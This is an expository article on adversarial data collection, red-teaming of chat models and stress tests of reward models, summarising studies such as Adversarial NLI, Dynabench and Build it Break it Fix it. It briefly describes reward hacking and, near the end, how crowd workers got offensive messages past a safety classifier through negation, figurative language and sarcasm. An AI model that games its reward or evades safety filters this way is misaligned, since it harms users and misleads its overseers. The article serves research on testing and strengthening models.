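# From adversarial data collection to human red-teaming and reward-model stress tests

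## Adversarial data, red-teaming and reward models: the basic ideas

In adversarial data collection, people write examples that a running language model gets wrong but other people get right, and researchers use those examples to test or train the model. The method took shape around 2019 in work on classifiers, programs that sort texts into a few categories. Research groups soon applied it to chat models under the name red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output in order to find and fix weaknesses. A related method uses pairs of texts that differ in a single feature. Researchers now use it to test whether reward models, whose scores guide the training of chatbots, give high scores to good answers or merely to long or flattering ones.

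### Why ordinary data teaches shortcuts

The problem with ordinary datasets is clearest in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system receives a premise and a hypothesis and picks a label: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. For SNLI, a 2015 Stanford dataset that became a standard for the task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

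People who have to write many sentences quickly fall into habits. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and is talking to two men on a loading dock. A worker asked to contradict the caption wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Negation is the easiest way to contradict something, and workers used it so often that anyone can make a decent guess at the label from that sentence alone. The word "not" is a shortcut, which means a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the task is about.

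To measure how well a model could do using shortcuts, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It got 67% of SNLI right, compared with 34.3% for always picking the most common label. Hypothesis length was also a clue, since about half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words were neutral. They then split the test set into items this classifier got right (easy) and items it got wrong (hard). The best of three strong systems of the time scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. These systems had therefore probably learned something about the relation between the two sentences, but much less than one would infer from the overall score of 86.5%.

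Deleting the easy examples does not help much. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, where it becomes a shortcut to those labels instead. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not solve the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers without access to the premise also do well on machine-written data. An ordinary test set is a poor measure of progress because it comes from the same workers and contains the same shortcuts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a training method that gives less weight to shortcut-heavy examples. Removing the method lowers accuracy on SNLI by 0.20 percentage points, but such a small difference is little evidence of how much the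 model still relies on "not" and "nobody".

### The collection loop

One remedy Gururangan and colleagues suggested was to add an adversarial system to the collection process to flag examples that rely on overused tricks. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a similar system, with a person as the adversary and the model as the target. One round goes as follows.

1. A writer receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but should lead the running model to a different one.
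2. The writer immediately sees the probability the model gives to each label. If the model was right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones.
3. If the model was wrong, two other people check the label. When they do not both agree with the writer, a third person breaks the tie, and examples that remain in dispute go in the bin.
4. The researchers retrain the model on the new examples together with the old data, and the next round begins against the stronger model.

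Writers earned a bonus only for examples that survived the third step. This matters because the easiest way to beat a model is to attach the wrong label. In round one the model disagreed with the writer on 29.68% of examples, but verifiers confirmed an error on only 18.33%. In round two the figures were 16.59% and 8.07%, so about half of that round's apparent successes were not confirmed.

The falling error rate is progress to some extent, but retraining may not explain all of it, because Nie and colleagues also replaced the original model, BERT, with the more powerful RoBERTa. The test sets consist solely of verified errors, so the BERT model in the loop during round one scored zero on that round's test set. RoBERTa, with the same training data, scored 47.6%, where chance is 33%. A score on an adversarial test set therefore depends partly on which model's mistakes it contains.

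Later projects changed this procedure. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the loop into an open web platform for several tasks. For a fourth round of inference data, it used two models with different architectures as joint targets, so that the examples would not be tailored to one of them. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) separated adversarial writing from model retraining, which the original design had combined. In its static condition, writers work against a model that stays the same throughout, while in the dynamic condition the researchers retrain the model after every round. Verifiers also labelled each example without knowing the writer's label, which is a stricter check than asking them to confirm an answer.

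### What counts as an error

Deciding whether an example has fooled a classifier is fairly simple, because the right answer does not depend on the model and people can usually agree on it. Kiela and colleagues count an example as a success if the model misclassifies it and another person does not. Even here, the test is partly a matter of convention. In question answering, a program compares the words in the model's answer with those in the writer's and counts the model as fooled if the overlap is too small.

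A chat model produces open-ended text, so there is no correct label to check it against, and somebody must judge whether the text is bad. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to make an AI assistant misbehave and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. An error in this setting is a successful attack, as judged by the attacker, a reviewer or another model. These judgements are unreliable. When three reviewers rated attacks that the attackers had already rated, agreement among the four was 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Reducing the five-point scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49. Ratings with so little agreement are weak evidence for small differences between models.

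A reward model outputs a score that stands in for human opinion, so it makes an error when it gives the higher score to the response that people consider worse. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) takes the majority judgment of three people as the reference and uses "miscalibration" for the rate at which the reward model disagrees with it. This rate averaged 39.4% on the pairs built for the paper. The reference is only as firm as the agreement among those three people, so the difficulty with chat models also arises here, indirectly.

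### How a reward model learns, and what its score is for

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Nobody supplies that number during training. What people supply are preference pairs: two responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one they found better or less harmful. To get from pairs to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p and that item a beats item b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). If one writes each strength as e to the power of a score r, this becomes

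P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If response a scores 2 and response b scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose a in about 73% of comparisons. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference enters the formula. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) converts the difference to Elo points, the rating scale used in chess. One point of score is worth about 174 Elo points, which also gives a win rate of 73%.

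Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. In the example, if the rater chose a, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater chose b, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the scores in the other direction about 2.7 times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict the raters' choices.

Two limits follow from the formula. First, the label is relative. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, and "chosen" marks only the better one. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) partly addresses this by letting raters mark every option as bad, in which case training treats the options as having lost to an imaginary response with a score of zero. Second, the loss contains no term for the reason behind a choice. If raters like thorough answers, and thorough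 answers tend to be long, a score that rises with length will predict many choices correctly, which is the same problem as the earlier one with "not".

Developers use the reward model's score in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring responses more likely. In the other method, the system draws several responses from an unchanged chat model, scores them all and keeps the best. Ganguli and colleagues did this with sixteen samples and showed their attackers the two that scored as least harmful. Reinforcement learning uses more compute during training, while sampling uses more for every reply.

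Both procedures search for high scores, so errors in a reward model do more harm than their frequency suggests. A classifier that mishandles one odd type of sentence errs only when it meets one. A chat model under reinforcement learning can drift towards the type of response that the reward model overrates, until it produces little else. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. Developers limit it with penalties that keep the chat model close to its starting point, but these do not correct the reward model's errors. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can now reward correctness directly, though tone, helpfulness and harmlessness have no such check. Lambert describes learning from human preferences as only one part of current training.

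### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two texts that differ, as far as possible, in only one chosen feature. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowd workers make such pairs by hand. The workers edited each text so that a different label applied, and were told to make no unnecessary changes. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, they changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which changed the label from entailment to contradiction. Other workers then verified the labels. Because the edit changes the feature that determines the label, a sound classifier should change its answer.

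Tests of reward models usually alter something that should have little effect on the score. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, show an answer about the benefits of exercise, first as a plain sentence and then as a numbered list with the same content. Correlations in existing data cannot show whether the list format itself raises the score, because answers with lists may also be longer or more complete. To produce many such pairs, the researchers had a language model rewrite each answer to add the feature being tested, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that any other traces of machine rewriting would appear in both.

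The basic measure is skew, the share of pairs in which the response with more of the feature gets the higher score. A skew well above 50% is not necessarily a fault. People may also prefer lists, for example, and a good reward model should reflect that, so skew should be compared with human choices on the same pairs. The responses in a pair can also differ in more than the intended feature. Adding jargon makes an answer harder to read as well as more technical, and no rewrite can completely separate the two.

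An adversarial example starts from a model's failure, which can have any cause. In one item from *Adversarial NLI*, the passage reports the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis says that another individual "laid waste to" him. The model answered neutral, but the right label was entailment. The hypothesis's writer blamed the idiom, while a linguist who annotated the item tagged the idiom, the vocabulary and a presupposition, any of which might be the cause. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), which has experts write small variations on existing test items without reference to any model, calls adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of its own approach. The controlled method requires somebody to think of the feature beforehand, so a set of pairs designed to test length will not reveal that a reward model overrates flattery.

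### Tracing influence and comparing cases

These methods resemble one another, but the evidence that one influenced another varies in quality. Some researchers acknowledge an influence. Ganguli and colleagues describe their red-teaming as "heavily inspired by" earlier adversarial tests of classifiers, and Nie and colleagues credit work that pitted "builders" against "breakers". These acknowledgments establish a connection, but not which lessons the researchers took from the earlier work. Reuse of data is more tangible evidence. The inference task on *Dynabench* grew out of the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*, and a later method for automated red-teaming started from some 5,000 conversations in which crowd workers had attacked chatbots. Resemblance alone proves very little, because anyone running such a project might think of, for instance, paying a bonus for each verified success.

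Five questions make it possible to compare projects that differ in almost everything else.

1. Who attacks? For the hate-speech task on *Dynabench*, the organisers hired and trained analysts because they thought the material too complex for crowd workers. Different attackers can be expected to find different weaknesses.
2. Who verifies? The answers range from separate people who do not know the writer's label to attackers who grade their own work.
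3. Does the target change between rounds? Against a static model a trick that worked yesterday will work tomorrow. Wallace and colleagues found that writers' success rate stayed roughly level over twenty rounds against a fixed model and fell against one they kept retraining.
4. Does training on the data help beyond similar data? This calls for an out-of-distribution test, on data from a different source or a different method of collection. Better results on more examples from the same loop may show only that the model has learned the habits of a new group of writers.
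5. How varied are the examples? Writers who get paid for success have every reason to repeat what works. The task design can counteract this to some degree: in the sentiment task on *Dynabench*, workers who edited a sentence from a real review produced more diverse language than workers who started from a blank page.

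## Questions written to fool a model: what controlled experiments found

By 2021 adversarial data collection had produced large datasets for inference and question answering, and a public platform for making more. Nie and colleagues had collected 162,865 training examples over the three rounds of *Adversarial NLI*. *Beat the AI* (2020) introduced AdversarialQA, for which writers read a passage and asked questions about it. Each answer had to be a stretch of text from the passage, as in SQuAD, then the standard dataset for the task. Some writers worked against BiDAF, an older system, and others against BERT or RoBERTa. They could submit only questions that the model got wrong. Kiela and colleagues offered both tasks on *Dynabench*, and *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) later described a tool that sets up the web pages and model hosting for a new task from a short configuration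 file.

Researchers hoped that adversarial data would give them harder tests and better training. Keeping the examples a model gets wrong makes tests harder more or less automatically, but it does not guarantee better training, and the early evidence for that benefit was thin. Nie and colleagues replaced part of the ordinary training data with adversarial examples while keeping the total size the same. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on the round-one development set, which contained the same kind of adversarial examples. Its accuracy barely changed on ordinary data, going from 93.2% to 93.3% on SNLI and staying at 90.8% on MNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text.

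On existing stress tests, each built around one weakness, adding the adversarial examples to RoBERTa's training raised accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%. Accuracy on negation and on misleading word overlap moved by half a point or less. Nie and colleagues found that numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of the round-one examples they analysed and 32% of the round-two examples, so the model may have improved most where the writers had attacked it most. But the new examples also had longer passages than SNLI, and there were more than 160,000 of them. Measuring how much trying to fool a model had contributed would require a control group, in which similar people write about the same passages with no model to fool.

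Three controlled experiments from 2021 tested the method using versions of the *Dynabench* interface. Douwe Kiela, who had worked on both *Adversarial NLI* and the platform, co-wrote all three papers. Because the method's own developers were testing it, their unfavourable results are more convincing and their favourable ones a little less so.

### A randomised trial with 741 writers

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, had 741 crowd workers write five questions per passage, using the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles as passages. They randomly assigned each worker to try to fool BERT, try to fool a comparable model called ELECTRA, or write questions without a model. All workers earned $0.75 per passage. Those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so fooling it on all five doubled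 their pay. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, and the study took seven months and cost about $50,000.

The researchers then built training sets in matched threes. Suppose that two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT.

- The "fooled" set took those two questions.
- The "random" set took any two of the same five, whether or not they had fooled BERT.
- The ordinary set took any two questions that the group without a model had written about that passage.

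All three sets therefore covered the same passages, with the same number of questions on each passage, and had about 11,300 training questions each. A second trio, built around ELECTRA, had about 14,600 per set. The random set can be used to separate the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding, which earlier work had not distinguished.

Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times each on every set, then tested them on AdversarialQA and on twelve datasets from MRQA, a 2019 competition that measured how well question-answering systems perform on unfamiliar material. The table shows some of the results for RoBERTa with the BERT trio. The scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly, and the last row is a plain average of the twelve published MRQA scores.

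| Test set | Trained on "fooled" | Trained on "random" | Trained on ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| AdversarialQA, written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
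| Average of the twelve MRQA sets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved scores on AdversarialQA, which other people had written about other passages, so the benefit was not confined to one group of writers. It lowered scores on most of the twelve MRQA datasets. The harm was greater for BERT, which scored significantly higher on nine of the twelve when trained on ordinary questions, and by more than ten points on six. The main exception is DROP, which was also collected adversarially.

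Most of the loss comes from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training RoBERTa on questions from people who were trying to fool a model lowered its score by 1.3 points on average compared with training on ordinary questions, while training on only those that fooled it lowered the score by 5.9. The fooled set also hurt performance when it was combined with other data. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the MRQA sets after training on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the ordinary set raised this to 47.7 and adding the random set raised it to 47.0, but adding the fooled set lowered it to 42.2.

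One likely reason is that the bonus changed what people asked. Writers who notice that BERT always finds dates and names can't earn a bonus by asking about them. Of the 1,130 development questions in each set, those beginning with "when" fell from 148 in the ordinary set to 103 in the random set and 50 in the fooled set. Those beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 182 to 159. A model trained on the fooled set gets little practice at the simple questions that are common in most test sets. Kaushik and colleagues suggested asking workers in future to edit existing questions, much as people do when writing counterfactual pairs.

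Wrong answer labels may also have contributed. The checkers reviewed only about a fifth of the questions, although the researchers discarded all the work of any writer whose checked questions were invalid at least 20% of the time. The sizes of the final datasets suggest that BERT failed on about 27% of the questions written against it. If writers had marked the wrong answer in 5% of cases and BERT never gave that same answer, those cases would make up 5 of every 27 apparent failures, or 19% of the fooled set, compared with 5% of the random set. The trial's results can't distinguish this explanation from the loss of easy questions, and both may be true.

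### Twenty rounds on ten passages

A single round against a static model leaves out the retraining that was part of the original idea. Wallace and colleagues thought retraining might take many rounds to help, and set out to run twenty.

Twenty rounds over thousands of passages would have been very expensive, so the researchers used ten paragraphs from old books in Project Gutenberg, an online library. Crowd workers wrote hypotheses that either followed from a paragraph or did not, ten at a time so that they could learn how the model behaved. Each round produced 550 hypotheses in each of three conditions: no model, a static model and a dynamic model. Both model conditions started from the same RoBERTa, already trained on SNLI, MNLI and a third inference dataset. A round took about a day, and all three conditions ran at the same times of day in case the hour affected the quality of the work.

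Three people labelled each hypothesis blind, and it was kept if they all agreed. If they did not, two more people labelled it, and it was kept if it got four votes out of five. Of the 11,000 hypotheses in each condition, 7,684 were kept in the condition with no model, 7,102 in the one with the static model and 6,911 in the one with the dynamic model. Writers earned a bonus only if an example both fooled the model and passed this check.

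For the final test, three of the researchers wrote 680 examples and five outside specialists wrote another 320, all without using a model. The researchers removed 21 examples that crowd workers could not label reliably. In the first four rounds, models trained on ordinary data did best on this test. Their accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After round twenty, the dynamic condition had reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the condition without a model, whose accuracy was therefore roughly 79%. The static condition finished between these two, and all the differences were statistically significant. Crowd workers scored 93.2%.

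This comparison gives each condition the same number of hypotheses, though adversarial ones cost about twice as much. Wallace and colleagues argue that the dynamic data was still better value, because ordinary data had stopped helping well before the end. The benefit partly carried over to ALBERT, a model that had not been in the loop. Its accuracy was 83.1% with ordinary data, 84.6% with static data and 85.8% with dynamic data. Dynamic data reduced errors by 16% relative to ordinary data, compared with 26% for RoBERTa, so some of the original advantage was probably specific to RoBERTa.

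Wallace and colleagues then cut the datasets to equal size and looked for what distinguished them. The last two rows below are not part of that comparison, but give the balance of labels in each full dataset to help interpret the two rows on shortcuts.

| Measure | No model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
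| Similarity to the closest other example (0–100) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Entailed, among hypotheses that mostly reuse the premise's words | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |
| Contradictions in the whole dataset | 58.5% | 56.3% | 54.6% |
| Entailments in the whole dataset | 41.5% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

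The dynamic examples were modestly more varied than the static ones. They contained 10% more distinct word pairs, but they were also 20% longer, and longer sentences add word pairs by themselves. The similarity score is better evidence because it compares each hypothesis with its nearest neighbour in the set, and by this measure the dynamic data was significantly more varied.

The writers seem to have removed the word-overlap shortcut from the dynamic data but left many of the clues that let a classifier guess the label from the hypothesis alone. In ordinary data, a hypothesis that reused the premise's words was 12.7 points more likely than average to be entailed. In dynamic data, this fell to 1.9 points. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis did 5.7 points worse on dynamic data than on ordinary data. But the dynamic labels were more evenly balanced, so a classifier that always guessed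 "contradiction" would also have done 3.9 points worse. The hypothesis-only classifier's advantage over that guess therefore shrank by only 1.8 points.

The twenty-round study used only ten passages, so it cannot establish whether its training makes a model better at inference in general. By the end, the model had trained on about 700 examples per passage, and every question in the expert test was about one of the same ten passages. Models from all three conditions scored about the same as the starting model on two tests with other material, the second MNLI test set and HANS, which targets the word-overlap shortcut. The study therefore addresses a narrower question than the randomised trial. It found that persistent attacks improve coverage of familiar material. On unfamiliar material, it found neither the benefit the researchers had hoped for nor the harm that Kaushik and colleagues had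 measured.

### Rewarding successes but keeping failures

The third experiment did find a benefit on unfamiliar material. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) mainly studied software that suggests questions to writers, but they also needed a baseline without it. They randomly assigned workers to write ordinary or adversarial questions about Wikipedia passages and collected 2,000 validated examples of each. The adversarial group earned a bonus for beating the model but could also submit questions it got right. This was a deliberate change from AdversarialQA, which had accepted only questions the model got wrong.

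The change made adversarial questions almost as quick to write as ordinary ones, with median times of 61.5 and 57.2 seconds. An ELECTRA model trained on the adversarial questions averaged 58.8 on the MRQA sets, against 52.0 for one trained on ordinary questions, on a scale of 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for overlapping words. Scores rose by 5.8 to 9.5 points on the three parts of AdversarialQA and fell by 0.7 on SQuAD.

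The model in the loop was the strongest on *Dynabench* at the time, and it failed on only 1.86% of the adversarial questions, or about 37 in 2,000. So few examples can hardly explain a gain of nearly seven points, so the other 98% must have been useful too, presumably because people trying to outwit a model write more demanding questions even when it answers correctly. This fits the difference between the fooled and random sets in the randomised trial.

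The looser incentive can explain why accepting only successful questions is wasteful, but not why one experiment found a gain and the other a loss, because Kaushik and colleagues used nearly the same incentive. Their workers also earned a bonus for each question that beat the model and could submit questions that didn't. The random set included those failures, but on most unfamiliar material, models trained on it still did slightly worse than models trained on ordinary questions.

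Several other differences between the studies might explain their different results. Bartolo and colleagues had three people check every question, while Kaushik and colleagues checked about a fifth. Bartolo and colleagues also used a target model that was much harder to beat, which may have stopped writers from learning which easy questions to avoid, and they trained on 2,000 examples instead of 11,300 or more. They suggest that adversarial data helps most when there is little of it, but Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary data did better in the early rounds. The two findings may be compatible, because the tasks differ and the RoBERTa model that Wallace and colleagues used could already do inference before the first round. Better verification looks like the most plausible of these explanations, given how easily wrong answers can be mistaken for successes, but none of the experiments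 varied it separately.

The suggestion software also helps test whether more successful attacks make better training data. It showed the writer a machine-written question to accept, edit or ignore. In some conditions it chose questions that the target model was likely to get wrong, and in some it also proposed the answer. The best combination for fooling the model raised the failure rate from 1.86% to 9.53%, and another cut the working time per confirmed success from 81 minutes to 11. Some of the assisted datasets beat the baseline on the hardest parts of AdversarialQA, but all fifteen assisted adversarial datasets fell short of it on the MRQA average, with scores from 54.5 to 58.4.

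A bonus also rewards whatever the platform counts as a failure. For *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), who all had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language technology, wrote 100 questions on *Dynabench* themselves. The platform marked a model's answer as right if its word-overlap score was above 40%. They asked what a film producer was working on, which the passage gave as a sequel to *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*. The model named only the original film, but the platform accepted this because most of the words matched. By their count, the model was wrong 55 times, and the platform missed 10 of these errors.

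The three question writers exploited the model's preference for short answers by asking for things like the "full location" of a television show's plot. They also admit that many of their successful questions were unnatural and probably of little use in real life. A hundred questions by three people are too small a sample to draw conclusions about crowd workers in general. But if a fair share of the questions that fool models are of this kind, that would help explain why training on them might not help with questions that people ask for other reasons.

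### Why progress can stall after three rounds

None of these experiments shows what would happen if the loop ran indefinitely. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied this question mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They begin with a fixed collection D of all the cases that matter and an initial dataset drawn from it. Each round has three steps.

1. Developers train a model on the current dataset. They cannot train it perfectly, so its error rate may exceed the best possible one by up to some amount ε.
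2. Annotators find every case in D that this model gets wrong.
3. The next dataset is an equal mixture of the initial data and the errors from each round so far.

The final answer for each case is the majority vote of all the models. If ε were zero, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, so no two models would be wrong about the same case and a vote among three would always be right.

Imperfect training still brings a large gain at first. If the initial data is a full collection of 10,000 sentences and ε is 10%, the first model gets 1,000 sentences wrong. Half the weight of the next dataset goes to the whole collection and half to those 1,000 errors. If the second model gets 10% of each half wrong, it makes 1,000 errors overall and repeats 100 of the first model's. The third dataset has three equal parts, and a model that gets 10% of each wrong repeats 100 errors from each of its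 predecessors. The majority is wrong only where at least two models are, which is at most 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 sentences, so the error rate falls from 10% to no more than 3%. In general, three rounds reduce the error rate from the order of ε to the order of ε², as long as the initial data resembles D closely enough.

After that, the mixture becomes a problem. Once ten sets of errors have been added, the dataset has eleven equal parts, each with about 9.1% of the weight. A model can get every sentence in one part wrong and still meet its 10% error target, so nothing in the procedure stops it from forgetting everything it learned in an earlier round. Shirali and colleagues prove that in the worst case these errors can coincide so that the vote's error rate never falls below ε²/8, regardless of the number of rounds or how the votes are weighted. In the example, that is 0.125%, or about 12 sentences.

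Shirali and colleagues use "no provable benefit" after three rounds to mean that the guaranteed error remains proportional to ε². The constant in front of ε² can still fall, and a reduction from 300 errors to 12 would be very useful in practice.

Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sentences have labels assigned by coin toss. Even an ideal model will get about 250 of these wrong. If it makes another 100 genuine mistakes, annotators will return 350 apparent errors, of which 71% are noise. Mixing these half and half with the original data raises the share of coin-toss sentences from 5% to 38% in a single round. The developers then spend much of their effort teaching the model something it cannot learn. Shirali and colleagues show that whenever the share of random labels is larger than ε, randomly labeled cases can take up a substantial part of the dataset for several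 rounds. More attentive annotators would not help, because the procedure is already working as intended with the labels it has.

To see whether the worst case was realistic, they simulated the loop on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. They kept only examples that a reference model had classified correctly, so that a perfect score was possible, and gave more weight to the examples each new model got wrong. Across 50 runs on SNLI and 100 on CIFAR-10, the average error levelled off above zero. But the simulated annotators could only pick examples already in the dataset, whereas a person can write a sentence unlike any of them.

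This result is compatible with the study in which dynamic data was still increasing its advantage long after round three, mainly because a round means something different in each. The theory assumes that annotators find every error at once, whereas 550 hypotheses expose only a small sample of them, so twenty real rounds may amount to less than one theoretical round. The final models of Wallace and colleagues were also far above the floor. They made errors on 15.6% of the expert test, and taking that figure as ε puts the floor at about 0.3%. Wallace and colleagues also tested the latest model, trained on all the data so far, instead of a vote among all twenty, and a model that sees more data each round need not keep the same ε.

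For the same reasons, the theory explains less about the disappointing experiments than Shirali and colleagues suggest when they present it as a causal account of the bottlenecks others had observed. Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round, so forgetting across rounds cannot have caused their result. The part about label noise is more relevant to them, because it applies even after one round and they had checked only a fraction of their labels. It also helps explain why the researchers in the twenty-round study threw out 37% of the dynamic examples at verification. Shirali and colleagues show that running the three-round procedure three times in sequence and combining the results can get past the first error floor. This reduces the error to the order of ε³, but it takes nine rounds and much more organisation.

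### Claims to check against later cases

These experiments used classifiers and question-answering systems whose answers people can check, but they support some claims specific enough to test on chat models and reward models.

1. *Training on attacks helps mainly against similar attacks.* A drop in successful attacks of the kind used in training is weak evidence of general robustness. The test needs attacks from another source, along with ordinary requests, since on these the randomised trial found losses.
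2. *Failed attempts are worth keeping.* Training on a random sample of all attempts should generalise better than training on the same number of successes.
3. *A higher success rate for attackers does not make better training data.* Tools or bonuses that multiply successes should be judged by how the trained model performs on independent tests.
4. *Retraining the target between rounds pays off late.* An advantage over a fixed target, or over ordinary data, may not appear in a project of two or three rounds, and a fair comparison allows for the extra cost of adversarial examples.
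5. *Wrong labels collect among the apparent successes.* Checking a random sample of all examples will underestimate the problem. It should be more serious for chat models, where reviewers often disagree about whether an attack succeeded at all.

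## From breaking a safety classifier to provoking a chatbot, 2019–2020

Adversarial data collection reached AI safety through two projects at Facebook AI Research. In the first, crowd workers wrote offensive messages that a classifier would pass as harmless. In the second, they talked to chatbots and tried to get offensive replies. The first project's influence on the second is easy to trace, because Emily Dinan and Jason Weston worked on both and the first paper ends with a suggestion to apply the method to systems that generate text. The models are long obsolete, so their scores are only of historical interest.

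### Getting offensive messages past a classifier

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed their procedure from computer security, where some teams write programs and others attack them. They started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, roughly a tenth of them offensive. Crowd workers then tried to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. The researchers told them to treat a message as offensive if it would be out of place in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online.

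Workers could earn five points in a session and had two tries at each. The points had no cash value, though the researchers gave bonuses for good effort. Half the time, the interface suggested a topic, such as Gouda cheese or bowling, to keep the messages varied. Once the researchers had 1,000 successful messages, they retrained the classifier on those messages and the Wikipedia comments, and started the next round. They ran three rounds. For comparison, they collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who weren't trying to beat a classifier. They added nine safe messages from crowd workers' small talk for every offensive message in both collections.

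The average score fell from 4.56 points in round one to 2.56 in round two and 1.6 in round three. A similar fall in *Adversarial NLI* was hard to interpret because Nie and colleagues had also switched to a more powerful model, whereas Dinan and colleagues used the same type of model throughout. From round two, a message had to fool the original classifier as well as the latest one, but this made the task only slightly harder, since fewer than 1% of messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original. Retraining the classifier is therefore the most likely reason scores fell.

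People also wrote differently when they were attacking the classifier. Annotators compared 100 ordinary messages with 100 from the first round of attacks, without knowing where the messages came from.

| Feature | Written without a classifier | Written to fool the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
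| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

One attacker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Others relied on the reader knowing, for instance, that many cultures find eating cats offensive. Profanity dropped partly because the classifier had already learned to catch swearing and workers could score only with messages it missed. Counts over the full collections confirm this drop and the rise in negation. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of ordinary messages and 9.8% of those from round three. The differences in figurative language and world knowledge were measured only in the 100-message samples and could be chance.

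### What the retrained classifier gained and lost

Dinan and colleagues scored their classifiers by F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a classifier catches with the share of the messages it flags that are offensive. A perfect score is 100. The two retrained classifiers below had the same amount of new data.

| Test set | Original classifier | Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | Retrained on three rounds of attacks |
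|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Attacks from round one | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Attacks from round two | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Attacks from round three | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros are by design, because every test attack had to get past the original classifier. The round-three figures are more informative, with the classifier trained on attacks catching half of the messages, compared with 8% for the one trained on ordinary messages. But the comparison favours the classifier trained on attacks, because its training attacks and the test attacks came from the same procedure.

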